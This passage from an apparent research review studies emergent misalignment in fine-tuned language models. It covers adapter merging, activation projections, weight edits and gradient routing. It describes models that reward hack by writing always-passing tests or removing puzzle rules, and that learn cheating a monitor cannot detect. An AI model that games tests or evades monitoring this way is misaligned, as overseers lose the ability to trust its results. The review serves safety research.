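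For similar datasets, the evidence of a shared internal cause is strong enough to reject the view that each subject's misbehavior is isolated from the others. The medical, financial and sports model organisms were trained on different subjects but shift activations in much the same way, and models trained on these three subjects rely on some of the same attention heads. Financial training also makes bad medical answers more likely. How much of the shared change is specific to harm remains open, but the change is not confined to one subject, as it would be if the misbehaviors were isolated.

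The evidence that fine-tunes in different clusters share an internal cause is weak or contradictory, but this does not support containment. The Olmo models trained on medical advice and on insecure code had almost orthogonal misalignment directions, yet both misbehaved on ordinary prompts outside their training subjects. Two fine-tunes can therefore have separate internal causes while the misbehavior from each still spreads widely. Low similarity between activation directions, like low similarity between weight updates, does not show that misbehavior is contained.

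A shared internal direction doesn't prove that misbehavior spreads, either. Two adapters could write along the same direction but respond only to prompts about their own subjects, and both would then be contained. The known model organisms aren't contained in this way, since they also give bad answers to unrelated questions. A shared direction helps explain those answers, and it gives a reason to expect misbehavior from a new fine-tune on similar data, even if its weight update looks unlike any seen before.

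## What merging does to narrow and broad misbehavior

The medical and financial organisms were trained on different subjects but shift a model's activations in similar ways. If that similarity affects answers, merging the two should preserve the misbehavior they share, and merging either one with a harmless fine-tune should weaken it. Zhou and Rodolà ran both kinds of merge and scored the harmful adapters' misbehavior on general questions. For merges with a harmless fine-tune, they also scored it on questions from the harmful adapter's own subject.

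### How they built and scored the merges

The experiments used four released model organisms, a medical and a financial adapter for each of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each merge is the weighted sum (1 − λ)ΔW₁ + λΔW₂, where ΔW₁ is the harmful update and ΔW₂ is the update merged with it. At λ = 0.4, the harmful update is scaled to 60% of its original strength.

Zhou and Rodolà merged a harmful adapter with one of three partners: the harmful adapter from the other subject, a harmless adapter trained on an unrelated task, or a random adapter. A much longer update would dominate the merge even at a small share, so they rescaled the partner's update to match the length of the first adapter's update in every matrix the adapters modify.

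Retention is the merged model's misalignment rate divided by the harmful adapter's rate before merging. If the rate on the eight general questions falls from 30% to 12%, for example, retention is 40%. Retention of the trained behavior is measured on the eight matching questions set in medicine or finance. The original models gave no misaligned answers on either set, so a retention of zero means the measured misbehavior is gone.

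### Two harmful adapters reinforce each other

When both adapters in a merge are harmful, the natural reference is the average of their rates, weighted by their shares. The merged medical and financial adapters reached 83% to 96% of that average on the general questions at every share tested.

| Partner's share | Qwen, harmful partner | Qwen, harmless partner | Llama, harmful partner | Llama, harmless partner |
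|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 89% | 78% | 92% | 77% |
| 0.2 | 91% | 62% | 86% | 45% |
| 0.3 | 83% | 37% | 88% | 19% |
| 0.4 | 96% | 10% | 83% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 95% | 1% or less | 92% | 1% or less |

In an equal mix, each update acts at half strength. Mixing a harmful update with a harmless one leaves almost no broad misbehavior. Mixing the medical and financial updates with each other preserves nearly all of it, so their effects on answers to general questions seem to add up. If those effects were independent, the mix should cause little more broad misbehavior than a single harmful update at half strength.

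A simple numerical example shows how this could work. Suppose a harmful update pushes the model 3 units toward a harmful answer on questions about its own subject and 1.5 units on general questions, and the answer becomes harmful when the total push exceeds 1. Averaging this update with a harmless one halves the push on general questions to 0.75, so the answer stays acceptable. Averaging two harmful updates gives a push of 0.75 from each, or 1.5 in total, so the answer is harmful again.

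This evidence from the answers themselves supports the idea of a shared internal cause. The interaction occurs on questions outside medicine and finance, so a merging benchmark limited to those subjects could not detect it. The harmless adapter may account for part of the contrast if it pushes toward good answers. The retention figures also don't show whether the merged model misbehaves in the same way as its parents, since Domingues and colleagues found very different kinds of misbehavior in models with similar rates on these eight questions.

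### A harmless partner removes the broad misbehavior first

Both kinds of misbehavior fade as a harmless partner's share of the merge grows, but the broad kind fades faster. For the medical adapter on Qwen, retention was 8 percentage points lower for broad misalignment than for the trained behavior at a share of 0.1. At 0.4, the merged model retained 10% of its broad misalignment and 37% of its trained behavior.

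Zhou and Rodolà compared retention of the trained behavior and the broad misbehavior at seven shares for each of the four organisms. Retention of the trained behavior was significantly higher in 22 of the 28 comparisons and significantly lower in none. Most of the other six were at the ends of the range, where either little or almost everything had faded. Merging the Llama adapters with a mathematics adapter and a retrieval adapter brought the total to 44 of 56, again with none significantly lower. Changing the judge's cutoffs for alignment and coherence left between 19 and 22 of the original 28 comparisons significant.

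Merging with random adapters produced the same order, and so did scaling down the harmful update without a partner. The order therefore doesn't depend on what the harmless partner has learned.

A merged model can therefore look safer than it is. Suppose an adapter originally gives misaligned answers to 30% of general questions and 60% of medical ones. With the retention figures for Qwen at a share of 0.4, those rates fall to 3% and 22%. A developer who samples 50 answers to general questions then has about a 22% chance of seeing no misaligned answers. People usually notice this kind of fine-tune because of its broad misbehavior, which disappears before the harm that the adapter was trained to do.

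Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that mixing data instead of weights can also give false reassurance. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code combined with ordinary helpful chat. Even when insecure code made up 90% of the data, fewer than 0.4% of answers to the eight general questions were misaligned. When a system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, the rate rose to 25.0%.

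### Whether the two behaviors are separable

If a merged model still misbehaves on medical questions but rarely on general ones, its misbehavior is nearly contained. This could mean that the harmful update has two partly separable components, one for the trained behavior and one for the broad misbehavior, and that merging removes the broad one first.

Training results support this reading. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, saved checkpoints while fine-tuning open models on insecure code. Seven runs led to broad misalignment. In five of them, an earlier checkpoint had learned at least 90% of the insecure-coding skill and was not significantly more misaligned than a model trained on secure code. Across all seven runs, the last checkpoint that was not significantly more misaligned had learned an average of 93% of the skill. In these models, most of the trained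 behavior can exist without measurable broad misbehavior.

But different rates of fading don't require two components. The update in the small model above has no separate parts, but it affects general questions less than medical ones. Reducing it to 60% lowers the push on medical questions from 3 to 1.8 and the push on general questions from 1.5 to 0.9. The latter falls below the threshold first, so general answers become acceptable while medical answers remain harmful. An intervention that removed the trained behavior and left the broad misbehavior in place would be stronger evidence for two components, but none of the 56 comparisons went in that direction.

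The questions also support this simpler explanation. The questions that test the trained behavior are the general questions moved into a medical or financial setting, and few of them ask for the kind of advice in the training data. In one financial question, for example, a user who is bored while waiting in a bank asks what to do. Dubiński and colleagues constructed a question in almost the same way. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for poisonous fish dishes, and then asked about boredom on a fishing trip. The answers were misaligned 8.7% of the time, compared with 0% for an ordinary road trip. They interpreted this differently, as broad misalignment that appears only when the prompt resembles the training data.

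Under that interpretation, the behavior that remains after dilution in Zhou and Rodolà's merges may partly be broad misbehavior on prompts closer to the training data. This would fit the gradual decline with distance that Li and colleagues found. Testing the merged models on actual requests for medical advice, and on questions at several distances from medicine, would help distinguish the two explanations.

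Zhou and Rodolà propose that the trained behavior is more redundant than the broad misalignment, meaning that more of the update can be lost before the behavior disappears. They kept random subsets of each harmful update's entries, without merging in a partner update, and the models retained a larger share of the trained behavior in all 30 comparisons. With 75% of the entries, Qwen retained 48% of its broad misalignment and 67% of its trained behavior. With 50%, it retained 1% and 7%, respectively.

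Keeping a random half of the entries at their original size is, on average, the same as halving the update and adding noise, so this test is closer to a repeat of the dilution experiment than to independent evidence of redundancy. Qwen retained almost as much of its broad misalignment with a random 75% of the entries (48%) as with a harmless partner at a share of 0.25 (51%). Keeping the largest entries preserves much more of the update's strength than keeping random ones, and keeping only the largest 25% retained 74% of the broad misalignment and 86% of the trained behavior.

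Early stopping also doesn't always cleanly separate narrow misbehavior from broad misbehavior. Under adversarial prompts, an early checkpoint of DeepSeek-V3.1 did about as well as a version trained on secure code, but an early checkpoint of Qwen3-235B behaved like the fully trained model. For medical data, early stopping prevented untruthfulness from spreading in 67% of cases. Schreiber and Goldstein describe the misalignment as less separable when the training subject is closer to the misalignment.

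Narrow and broad misbehavior are therefore separable in the practical sense that a model with a weaker update can misbehave mostly near its training subject. This doesn't show that the two behaviors occupy different parts of the update, or that the fully trained model's misbehavior ever stayed mostly near that subject.

### Merge rules, natural lengths and LoRA

The weighted average is one of several merge rules. TIES drops the smallest entries of each update, chooses a sign for each weight and combines only the entries with that sign. DARE drops entries at random and enlarges the rest to compensate. Developers designed these rules to preserve performance on the trained tasks after merging.

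For the harmful adapters, weighted averaging and DARE preserved the most misbehavior, while TIES and DARE combined with TIES preserved the least. With a harmless partner at a share of 0.2, Qwen retained 55% of its broad misalignment and 70% of its trained behavior under weighted averaging, compared with 26% and 50% under TIES. TIES reduces both, so it does not selectively remove broad misbehavior. Yadav and colleagues found that merge rules performed alike on ordinary tasks at 64 billion parameters, so these differences may not hold for larger models.

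Dropping entries at random was very destructive in the random-subset experiment, where the remaining entries kept their original size. DARE also drops entries at random but enlarges the rest, and it did about as well as averaging. Much of the damage in the subset experiment therefore probably came from lost strength rather than from the loss of particular entries.

Developers don't usually rescale adapters to equal length before merging them, so Zhou and Rodolà also merged some at their natural lengths. With the mathematics adapter, the trained behavior again outlasted the broad misbehavior, and the difference was significant at all five shares tested. The retrieval adapter removed both behaviors at a share of only 0.1.

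Dilution can't explain that last result, because 90% of the harmful update was still in the merge. The retrieval adapter itself must have changed the answers, both to general questions and to questions about medicine or finance. Its effect was beneficial but extended well beyond retrieval, so a harmless fine-tune can also fail the containment condition.

All these experiments merged LoRA adapters. Merging whole models would also average the embeddings, normalization layers and output layer, which these adapters leave unchanged. The training method can also affect how far misbehavior spreads before any merging. Cundy found this for insecure code, as did Drake and Eberstadt. Drake and Eberstadt also tried to extract broad misalignment from a full fine-tune on insecure code by keeping only a low-rank part of its update. Misalignment rose slightly, but it rose just as much for a full fine-tune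 on secure code, so they could not identify a harmful component.

### Joint training can't be rebuilt from separate adapters

Developers might assume that testing two adapters separately and in combination shows what training on both datasets would produce. Zhou and Rodolà tested this assumption on activation oracles, which are adapters trained to answer questions about another model's activations. One oracle was trained to classify activations, another to answer questions about system prompts, and a third to do both.

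Researchers tested the oracles on a task that none had been trained on, recovering a secret word that another model had been trained to conceal. On Qwen3-8B, the jointly trained oracle was right 23.7% of the time, and neither single-task oracle exceeded 9.5%. Merges of the two single-task oracles scored between 6.2% and 12.6%. The best merge retained 84% of the joint oracle's classification ability but only 53% of its accuracy on secret words.

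The single-task updates had a cosine similarity of 0.08 on Qwen3-8B and 0.04 on Gemma-2-9B-IT, so interference between them was an unlikely cause. Zhou and Rodolà looked for the combination of the two that came closest to the joint update, by choosing α and β to minimize

‖ΔW_joint − αΔW_class − βΔW_question‖²

The best weighted combination of the two updates captured 37% of the joint update's squared length on Qwen and 30% on Gemma. Separate coefficients for every adapted matrix raised this only to 40% and 33%. No weighting of the two updates can reproduce the rest.

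These percentages alone don't prove that joint training added an ability. Kawamoto and colleagues trained the same CLIP model twice on the same task and found a cosine of 0.42 between the two updates. At that cosine, one update captures only 18% of the other's squared length. The tests of ability are more convincing. With the best combination of the single-task updates, the model found only 9.7% of the secret words, and with only the remainder of the joint update, it found none. As Zhou and Rodolà added the remainder back to the combination, accuracy rose almost linearly to 23.7%. Accuracy had to end there because the two parts add up to the joint update, but the separate parts didn't have to score so low.

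Merging orthogonal updates can therefore cause little interference and still fail to produce an ability that joint training produces. But this finding comes from oracles that answer questions about activations, which are very different from models that give bad advice, so it may not hold for misbehavior.

Nadaf ran a closer comparison of three models built from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Nadaf trained the first jointly on insecure code and bad medical, financial and sports advice, with about 230,000 tokens of answers split evenly among the four. For the second, Nadaf trained a separate adapter on each quarter of the data, then added the four updates together at full strength. Nadaf trained the third on a harmless mixture of the same size, also drawn from four domains.

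Nadaf measured how much each procedure raised the log-probability of fixed misaligned and aligned answers to the same set of unrelated questions. The difference between the two increases is the change in the margin M.

| Training | Misaligned answers, nats | Aligned answers, nats | Change in M, nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four bad domains jointly | +128.2 | +83.9 | +44.4 |
| Four bad adapters added | +115.6 | +62.1 | +53.5 |
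| Four harmless domains jointly | +115.2 | +77.2 | +38.0 |

Joint training raised the log-probability of the misaligned answers by 12.6 nats more than adding the adapters did (95% interval 9.3 to 16.0). Nadaf had chosen this measure in advance and concludes that spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more domains increases its broad effect. The result reverses on the full margin, which subtracts the log-probability of the aligned answers. Joint training is 9.2 nats lower on that measure (interval −12.9 to −5.4) because it also raised the aligned answers more than addition did.

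Neither measure closely tracks how often the models' sampled answers are misaligned. The harmless mixture raised the scores of the misaligned answers almost as much as the bad data did, yet only 1.0% of its sampled answers were misaligned, compared with 26.9% for joint training on bad data. The sampled answers also don't confirm the effect of spreading the data. The models trained on one bad domain averaged 15.4% misaligned answers, which was not reliably below the 26.9% for joint training, and the model trained on code and financial advice reached 41.0%.

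The comparison therefore shows that joint training and addition differ, but not which causes more misbehavior. The joint model was more misaligned than the harmless one on both log-probability measures and in sampled answers. That supports the narrower conclusion that the misbehavior comes at least partly from bad content, not just from variety in the training data.

### No study follows both properties across model sizes

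Merging models trained on ordinary tasks becomes easier as the models grow. *Task Addition and Weight Disentanglement in Closed-Vocabulary Models* (2025) found the same trend in image classifiers with a fixed set of labels, where weight disentanglement increased with model size. If separation in the weights kept misbehavior within the domain it was trained in, larger models should also confine it better.

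Schreiber and Goldstein found the opposite for insecure code. They trained GPT-4o and 12 open models with up to 671 billion parameters on insecure and on secure code. The models completed 240 sentences, such as one about how they would respond to a betrayal, and a judge scored the completions. The gap in scores between the insecure and secure versions grew with model size (correlation 0.67). Among the open models, only the two instruction-tuned ones above 200 billion parameters, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, were significantly misaligned in both training runs. On medical data, the correlation with size was 0.90.

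The organisms with 8 and 14 billion parameters already misbehave broadly after training on bad advice, so size is not the only influence. In Drake and Eberstadt's experiments with full fine-tuning on bad medical advice, about 24% of answers to the eight general questions were misaligned at 7 billion parameters and about 22% at 32 billion. But for insecure code, their lowest-rank adapters caused much more misalignment at 32 billion parameters than at 7 or 14 billion.

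No study found so far measures both weight-space separation and the spread of misbehavior on the same models across several sizes. Drake and Eberstadt come closest. They measured behavior at three sizes but analyzed the weight updates only at 32 billion parameters. Zhou and Rodolà tested two sizes from different model families, so any difference between them could come from the family rather than from size.

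The two trends suggest that larger models could be both easier to merge and more prone to broad misbehavior, which would count strongly against inferring containment from separation. But the trends come from different models, tasks and training data. A direct test would train harmful and harmless adapters at several model sizes within one family, using the same datasets at each size. It would then measure the cosine similarity between adapters, their retention after merging and their rates of broad misalignment on the same questions.

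## Removing the change from weights and from activations

Deleting the LoRA adapter or subtracting the whole task vector restores the original model. This works whether or not the misbehavior was contained, so it is not evidence either way. A more informative test removes only the part of the fine-tuning change that seems to cause the misbehavior. If the misbehavior sits in a separable part of the weights, removing that part should stop it and leave the rest of what the model learned.

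Nadaf ran tests of this kind on the weights and activations of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Most target the persona subspace, which Nadaf extracted from the original model by contrasting descriptions of reckless and cautious writers.

### Fine-tuning without the persona subspace

For these experiments, Nadaf extracted the subspace separately at layers 18, 24 and 30, with up to four directions in each. Let Q be the matrix whose columns are those directions. While fine-tuning the model on risky financial advice, Nadaf replaced the residual stream h after each of the three layers with

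h − QQᵀh

This projection removes the part of h that lies in the subspace and leaves the rest unchanged. Later layers can't use the removed part, and no gradient flows back through it, so changing the weights to move activations in those directions doesn't reduce the loss. Nadaf turned the projection off before testing, so any effect must come from what the weights learned while the subspace was missing.

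The table gives broad misalignment rates on 83 groups of prompts. It also covers two variants, one that projects the subspace out of a finished organism's activations and one that projects it out of the weight gradient.

| Persona subspace projected out of | Without projection | With projection | With a random subspace instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations, during training | 27.7% | 0.0% | 27.5% |
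| Activations, after training | 27.9% | 17.7% | 28.2% |
| Weight gradient, during training | 26.7% | 26.6% | no such run |

Projecting the subspace out of the activations during training prevented broad misalignment completely, and coherence rose from 86 to 96. The result was the same with sports data. After a second pass through the financial data, the misalignment rate was 0.02%, compared with 25.3% without the projection.

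The matched random control is important because removing any subspace does some damage. However, four random directions carry less than a thousandth of the residual stream's squared length on average, and the persona directions carry much more. Nadaf drew only one random subspace and didn't test one that the model uses as heavily as the persona subspace. The persona subspace also overlaps with the direction that marks the model's default assistant character, with an average cosine of 0.565. Removing this overlap from the subspace before training left the rate at 0.0%.

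The opposite intervention supports a causal role for the subspace. Nadaf added the subspace's leading direction to the residual stream of the original model, which had not been trained on bad advice. The dose is the length of the added vector as a share of the typical length of the stream's vectors. The broad misalignment rate was 0.3% at a dose of 0.15, 19.8% at 0.25 and 45.4% at 0.30, with at least 98% of answers coherent. Random vectors of the same length produced no misaligned answers at these doses.

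### The trained behavior disappears too

Fine-tuning with the projection was the most successful intervention in the study. It stopped the model from misbehaving in general, but it also kept the model from learning the reckless financial advice in its training data. The rate of bad advice in the training domain was 0.902 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.000 with the projection, although Nadaf had required in advance that it fall by no more than 0.05.

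This collapse is partly a result of how the two figures are measured. Both depend on the judge's alignment score, with different cutoffs, so anything that raises alignment everywhere lowers both. A harmless fine-tune kept its trained behavior at 1.000 under the projection, but for the same reason this is weak evidence that the projection preserves useful learning. Nadaf couldn't determine whether the projection had removed misalignment specifically or the ability to represent any character.

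Drake and Eberstadt found a better separation with insecure code, a skill that can be scored without judging how aligned an answer is. While training a LoRA adapter on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, they projected a single misalignment direction out of the activations in a band of late layers. They then turned the projection off and tested the model on the eight usual questions. The model was misaligned in 2.0% of its coherent prose answers, compared with 5.1% for a control trained with a random direction projected out. It still wrote insecure code in 8.0% of its coherent code answers, compared with 10.4% for the control.

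Two further training runs gave similar results, so this is fairly good evidence that a model can learn the trained behavior with less of the broad misbehavior. But the projection reduced the broad misbehavior without eliminating it, and it acted on activations during training. The result doesn't show that an ordinary fine-tune stores the two behaviors in different places.

Projection is less effective once a model has learned to misbehave. When Nadaf applied it to a finished model organism, it removed about a third of the misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt tested a 32-billion-parameter model fully fine-tuned on bad medical advice, using a direction computed from the model's own answers. Removing that direction from the most effective band of layers cut the rate of misaligned answers on the eight questions from 21.4% to 9.8%, while removing random directions left it near 22%. Removing it from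 every layer cut the rate to 3.1% but made more of the answers incoherent. A finished model may express its misbehavior through several routes, or projection may be a weaker tool after training. Nadaf's data don't distinguish these explanations.

### The same projection on the weight gradient

To block the persona directions in the weights, Nadaf pooled them from the three layers into one subspace of up to 12 dimensions and removed that subspace from every gradient of B, the LoRA matrix that writes to the residual stream. This filter kept the adapter from learning to write along those directions, but the adapter became just as misaligned as without it. The trained behavior was also unaffected (0.819 with the filter and 0.801 without). If fine-tuning stored the misbehavior in the persona directions, blocking them in the weights should have worked as well as blocking them in the activations.

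The activation and weight experiments differ in which matrices were trained as well as in where the projection acts. Nadaf trained adapters on seven types of matrix in the activation runs, but in the weight runs trained only the two types that write to the residual stream, the attention output and the feed-forward output. Each result is therefore a comparison with its own control, and the difference between 0.0% and 26.6% doesn't measure how much more effective one channel is than the other.

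One line of algebra helps explain how the filter can fail. Suppose a layer's input is z before fine-tuning and z′ after it, because earlier layers have changed. The change in what its weight matrix W writes to the stream is

(W + ΔW)z′ − Wz = ΔWz′ + W(z′ − z)

The filter removes the persona directions only from the first term, which the update produces directly. The second term comes from the original weights applied to a different input, and it can still have a component along those directions. A fine-tune can therefore change activations in the persona subspace through weights that it never changes.

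Nadaf also tried the reverse, keeping only the part of each gradient that lies in the persona subspace. This model gave misaligned answers 11.5% of the time, and its trained behavior fell to 0.507. An update confined to these dozen directions could still produce some broad misbehavior, even though an update that avoided them produced the full amount, so two updates with no output direction in common can both misalign the model. Similarly, changing either weight in f(x) = (a + b)x has the same effect.

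### Edits to finished weights

Developers would find it more convenient to train normally and cut the misbehavior out afterwards. Nadaf made three edits of this kind, using the same operation each time. For a matrix W that writes to the residual stream and a set of directions U, the edited matrix is

W − UUᵀW

It can no longer write anything along U.

Nadaf used one edit to test whether a general disposition to misbehave is separable from the ability to portray a bad character. Nadaf extracted directions for the disposition by describing the assistant itself as misaligned or aligned, and directions for the ability by asking for quotations from a villain or a neutral character. Subtracting the ability directions left about 99% of the disposition direction intact, so the two were almost orthogonal. Nadaf then removed the remaining direction from six matrices in the original model, two in each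 of the three layers.

Although the directions were nearly orthogonal, the edit did not selectively reduce the model's preference for misaligned answers. The margin for misaligned answers fell by 0.23 nats and the margin for writing villains in character fell by 0.46. If the two behaviors were separable in the way the geometry suggested, only the first margin should have fallen. The difference between the two drops isn't statistically significant, and the test is too weak to rule out a modest benefit.

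Another edit subtracted the persona directions from the weight updates of the medical, financial and sports organisms. These directions made up only 0.3% of each update, measured by squared length. Twelve random directions out of 5,120 would hold 0.23% of an update with no preferred direction, so the persona directions are barely overrepresented. The subtraction did not reduce the margin for misaligned answers clearly more than it reduced the trained behavior in any of the three organisms. The edit probably failed because it had so little to remove. The updates move activations along the persona subspace even though little of each update lies in that subspace.

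### Telling removal from suppression

A model can stop showing a behavior because an edit removed its cause or because the edit blocked one way of triggering it. Nadaf designed a reconstitution test to distinguish these cases by adding the persona direction back at increasing doses and recording the dose at which the model starts to favor misaligned answers again. If the edit removed the cause, the edited model should need a larger dose than the unedited one, or respond less to each increase. If the edit only blocked one way of triggering the behavior, the behavior should return at about the same dose as in the unedited model.

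For the third edit, Nadaf removed the full persona subspace from the same six matrices in the original model, then ran this test. The threshold was a 4-nat rise in the margin above the model's own starting level, and the doses increased in steps of 0.075.

| Model and injected direction | Margin gained per unit of dose | First dose above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited, persona direction | 62.9 | 0.15 |
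| Edited, persona direction | 76.4 | 0.15 |
| Edited, persona direction extracted again after the edit | 76.1 | 0.15 |
| Edited, random direction | 1.1 | none |

The edited model reached the threshold at the same dose and responded slightly more strongly. Nadaf also repeated the extraction on the edited model, in case the persona had moved to new directions that the injection would miss. About 97% of the newly extracted subspace lay inside the one the edit had supposedly cleared. By the standard of the test, the edit had at best suppressed the persona.

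This edit was almost certain to fail the test, because the injection adds the direction to the residual stream after each edited layer, and the edit doesn't change the later layers that turn the direction into harmful answers. To pass, an edit would have to change both how the model produces the direction and how it responds to it. The edit also changes only 6 of the model's 96 matrices of the two edited types. The other 90 can still write along the persona directions, which is probably why the subspace formed again.

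Nadaf also ran the test on a model that had never been fine-tuned to misbehave, and scored fixed answers instead of sampling new ones. The test therefore shows that the edited model was as easy to push toward misaligned answers as before the edit, but not that misbehavior returned in a fine-tuned model after being removed.

Even so, the idea behind the test is useful for anyone who claims to have removed misbehavior from a model. Both removal and suppression would produce a misbehavior rate of zero on a fixed set of questions. Measuring how much effort it takes to bring the behavior back, through an injected vector or further training, can distinguish them.

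### The weight directions no one has edited

All three edits used directions that Nadaf had found in activations. Directions found in the weight updates might have worked better. Nadaf also identified eight output directions shared by the weight updates of the three organisms. In a new fine-tune on financial advice, these eight directions accounted for 17.1% of the squared length of the adapter's output matrices, about a hundred times the 0.16% expected by chance. One of the three organisms was also trained on financial advice, so some of this overlap is unsurprising.

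Nadaf prevented a fine-tune from writing along these directions, but did not remove them from a finished model. The constraint reduced their share to 0.08%, but the broad misalignment rate fell only from 22.6% to 20.9%. The margin for misaligned answers dropped by 0.54 nats, compared with 0.15 nats when the constraint was applied to eight random directions. The constraint also cut the margin for writing convincing villains and other in-character text from 9.31 to 3.50, while the random constraint left that margin unchanged.

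Even when training couldn't use the part of weight space where the organisms' updates were most concentrated, the model learned almost as much misbehavior through other weights. This result comes from one run at full strength. Removing the directions from a finished organism could have a larger effect, because the model would have no chance to compensate.

All of Nadaf's results come from one 14-billion-parameter model with LoRA adapters. They show that several reasonable ways of finding the misbehavior in the weights fail, which is weaker than showing that no separable part exists.

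Some abilities do depend on parts of a model that researchers can remove after training. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for the attention heads that particular abilities depend on. They switched off random groups of heads, measured accuracy each time and used regression to estimate each head's contribution. In Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 14 billion parameters, switching off five heads chosen this way lowered performance on the target ability by up to 60%, with little effect on most unrelated tasks. The abilities tested included mathematics, coding, rhyming and swearing.

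These heads are necessary for an ability but not sufficient for it. When Bair and colleagues kept the selected heads and switched off most of the others, the models performed poorly. The abilities they studied came from ordinary training on varied data. The closest result for fine-tuned misbehavior is from Haseeb and Tahir, who found that replacing five heads reduced broad misalignment but didn't eliminate it.

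### Steering away from the direction can backfire

Blocking a direction in the activations during training worked. Drake and Eberstadt instead steered the activations away from the misalignment direction throughout training, while fully fine-tuning Qwen2.5 models on bad medical advice. They compared this with steering along random vectors of the same length. The rates are for the eight usual questions, averaged over three training runs per model size.

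| Model size | No steering | Steered away from the direction | Random steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 24.2% | 49.7% | 15.5% to 19.4% |
| 32 billion | 19.2% | 28.4% | 12.0% on average |

Misalignment rose in every run with steering away from the direction, and the random controls stayed at or below the unsteered level.

Drake and Eberstadt's explanation is that training compensates for the steering. Suppose the training data favor a value of 3 along the misalignment direction. If the developer subtracts 2 on every forward pass, the weights have to supply 5 to fit the data. When the developer stops subtracting, the value is 5. Projection doesn't cause this compensation, because it sets the value to zero whatever the weights supply. If this is right, adding the direction during training should have the opposite effect, since the weights then have less to learn. Other researchers have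 used that method to prevent unwanted traits.

Compensation is an interpretation of the results, but the measurements are solid for these two models and this dataset. They also show that we can predict little about an intervention's effect from a name like "misalignment direction". Projection and subtraction both reduce the direction's presence in the activations during training, yet projection prevented misbehavior in Nadaf's model while subtraction doubled it in Drake and Eberstadt's smaller one.

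### Routing a behavior into parameters that can be deleted

The best evidence that misbehavior can occupy a separable part of the weights comes from methods that deliberately put it there. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced the basic technique, in which a mask multiplies the gradients from each training example to control which part of the network that example can change. Developers can restrict the updates from all examples of an unwanted behavior to chosen parameters, then delete those parameters after training.

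Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, tested an improved version on a small model with 64 million parameters, trained from scratch on children's stories in English and Spanish. Their aim was to remove Spanish. In each layer they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 feed-forward units, then treated three groups of examples differently:

- Stories labeled as Spanish could change only the reserved parameters.
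- A quarter of the English stories ran with the reserved parameters set to zero, so that the rest of the model learned to work without them.
- All other stories trained the whole model in the usual way.

After training, the researchers set the reserved parameters to zero permanently.

Labels are never perfect, so they left some Spanish stories unlabeled on purpose and measured how much Spanish leaked into the rest of the model. They compared its error on Spanish with that of ordinary models trained on known amounts of Spanish. In one run, the training data included 144 million unlabeled Spanish tokens, and the error matched that of an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. Leakage is the second number divided by the first, or about 0.007. It stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabeled, and it was lower in larger models, although even the largest was tiny.

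Training on unlabeled Spanish stories could change every parameter, but it mostly changed the reserved ones. Once the labeled examples had made those parameters good at Spanish, training on more Spanish text seems to have strengthened that ability.

To test whether their method deletes knowledge or only suppresses it, Shilov and colleagues measured how quickly a model relearns what was removed. They used the method to remove biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, then fine-tuned the model on biology until it matched one that had never lost the subject. This took 350 steps, the same number needed by a model that had never seen articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment. A model treated with a standard unlearning method, which edits the model after training, needed only 50. By this measure, deleting the reserved parameters was nearly equivalent to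 never teaching the model biology, while the standard method mostly hid the knowledge.

### From knowledge to misbehavior

In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to a behavior rather than to a body of knowledge such as Spanish or biology. The behavior was reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by cheating. They trained Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning on arithmetic puzzles. The model had to return both a solution and the test that checks it, so it could cheat by returning a test that always passes, removing one of the puzzle's rules from the test, or swapping in an easier puzzle. An automatic monitor could detect only tests that always pass.

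The researchers gave the model two adapters, one to keep and one to delete after training. Answers that the monitor flagged could update only the second adapter, and all other answers updated both. The model also trained on separate programming problems with only the first adapter active. With both adapters active, the trained model cheated on up to 38% of puzzles. After the researchers deleted the second adapter, cheating of every kind fell to nearly zero, and the model solved about 16 percentage points more of the puzzles than it had before training.

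Two comparisons show that the routing mattered. When Ward and colleagues let every answer update both adapters and deleted one at the end, the model still cheated on about 22% of puzzles, so adding and removing a separate adapter is not enough. When they instead used the monitor to penalize cheating, the model stopped returning tests that always pass but learned a form of cheating the monitor couldn't detect. It removed the rule from the test on about 26% of puzzles.

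The researchers also adapted routing to ordinary fine-tuning and tested it on Qwen3-32B, with recorded coding sessions as training data. Half the sessions contained cheating, but the researchers labeled only a fifth of those. When a prompt told the trained model to cheat, it cheated on none of 99 new tasks, compared with about 80% for the model trained without routing and about 30% for the original model. Without that prompt, most methods had low cheating rates and routing's advantage was unclear. The experiment had one training run per method.

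The method can fail if the deleted adapter learns a kind of cheating that has little in common with the undetected kinds, because the undetected kinds can then end up in the adapter that stays. Useful skills can also end up in the deleted adapter, and in some of the smaller experiments the final model did worse on its intended task than a model trained with penalties.

### Why this separation is causal, and what it leaves open

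Researchers who compute the angle between two finished updates, or find a direction and subtract it, are looking for a separation that training may not have created. Gradient routing creates one during training. A mask determines which parameters the labeled examples can change, and training with the reserved part turned off teaches the rest of the model to work without it. Researchers then test the separation by deleting the reserved part and checking the model's outputs, and they compare the results with a run that didn't use routing. The evidence for separation comes from these interventions, not from cosine similarity.

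This is a counterexample to the view that misbehavior can't have a separable place in the weights. But it concerns removal, whereas containment is about how the model behaves while the parameters are still there. Ward and colleagues found that what the second adapter had learned sometimes carried over to other kinds of cheating in other environments, even though the adapter was separable enough to delete.

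None of these studies routed bad medical advice into a separate set of parameters and then asked the model general questions. In such an experiment, deleting those parameters might well remove both the bad advice and the broad misbehavior. That would be valuable for safety, but before deletion the model could be as broadly misaligned as any other model fine-tuned on bad medical advice.

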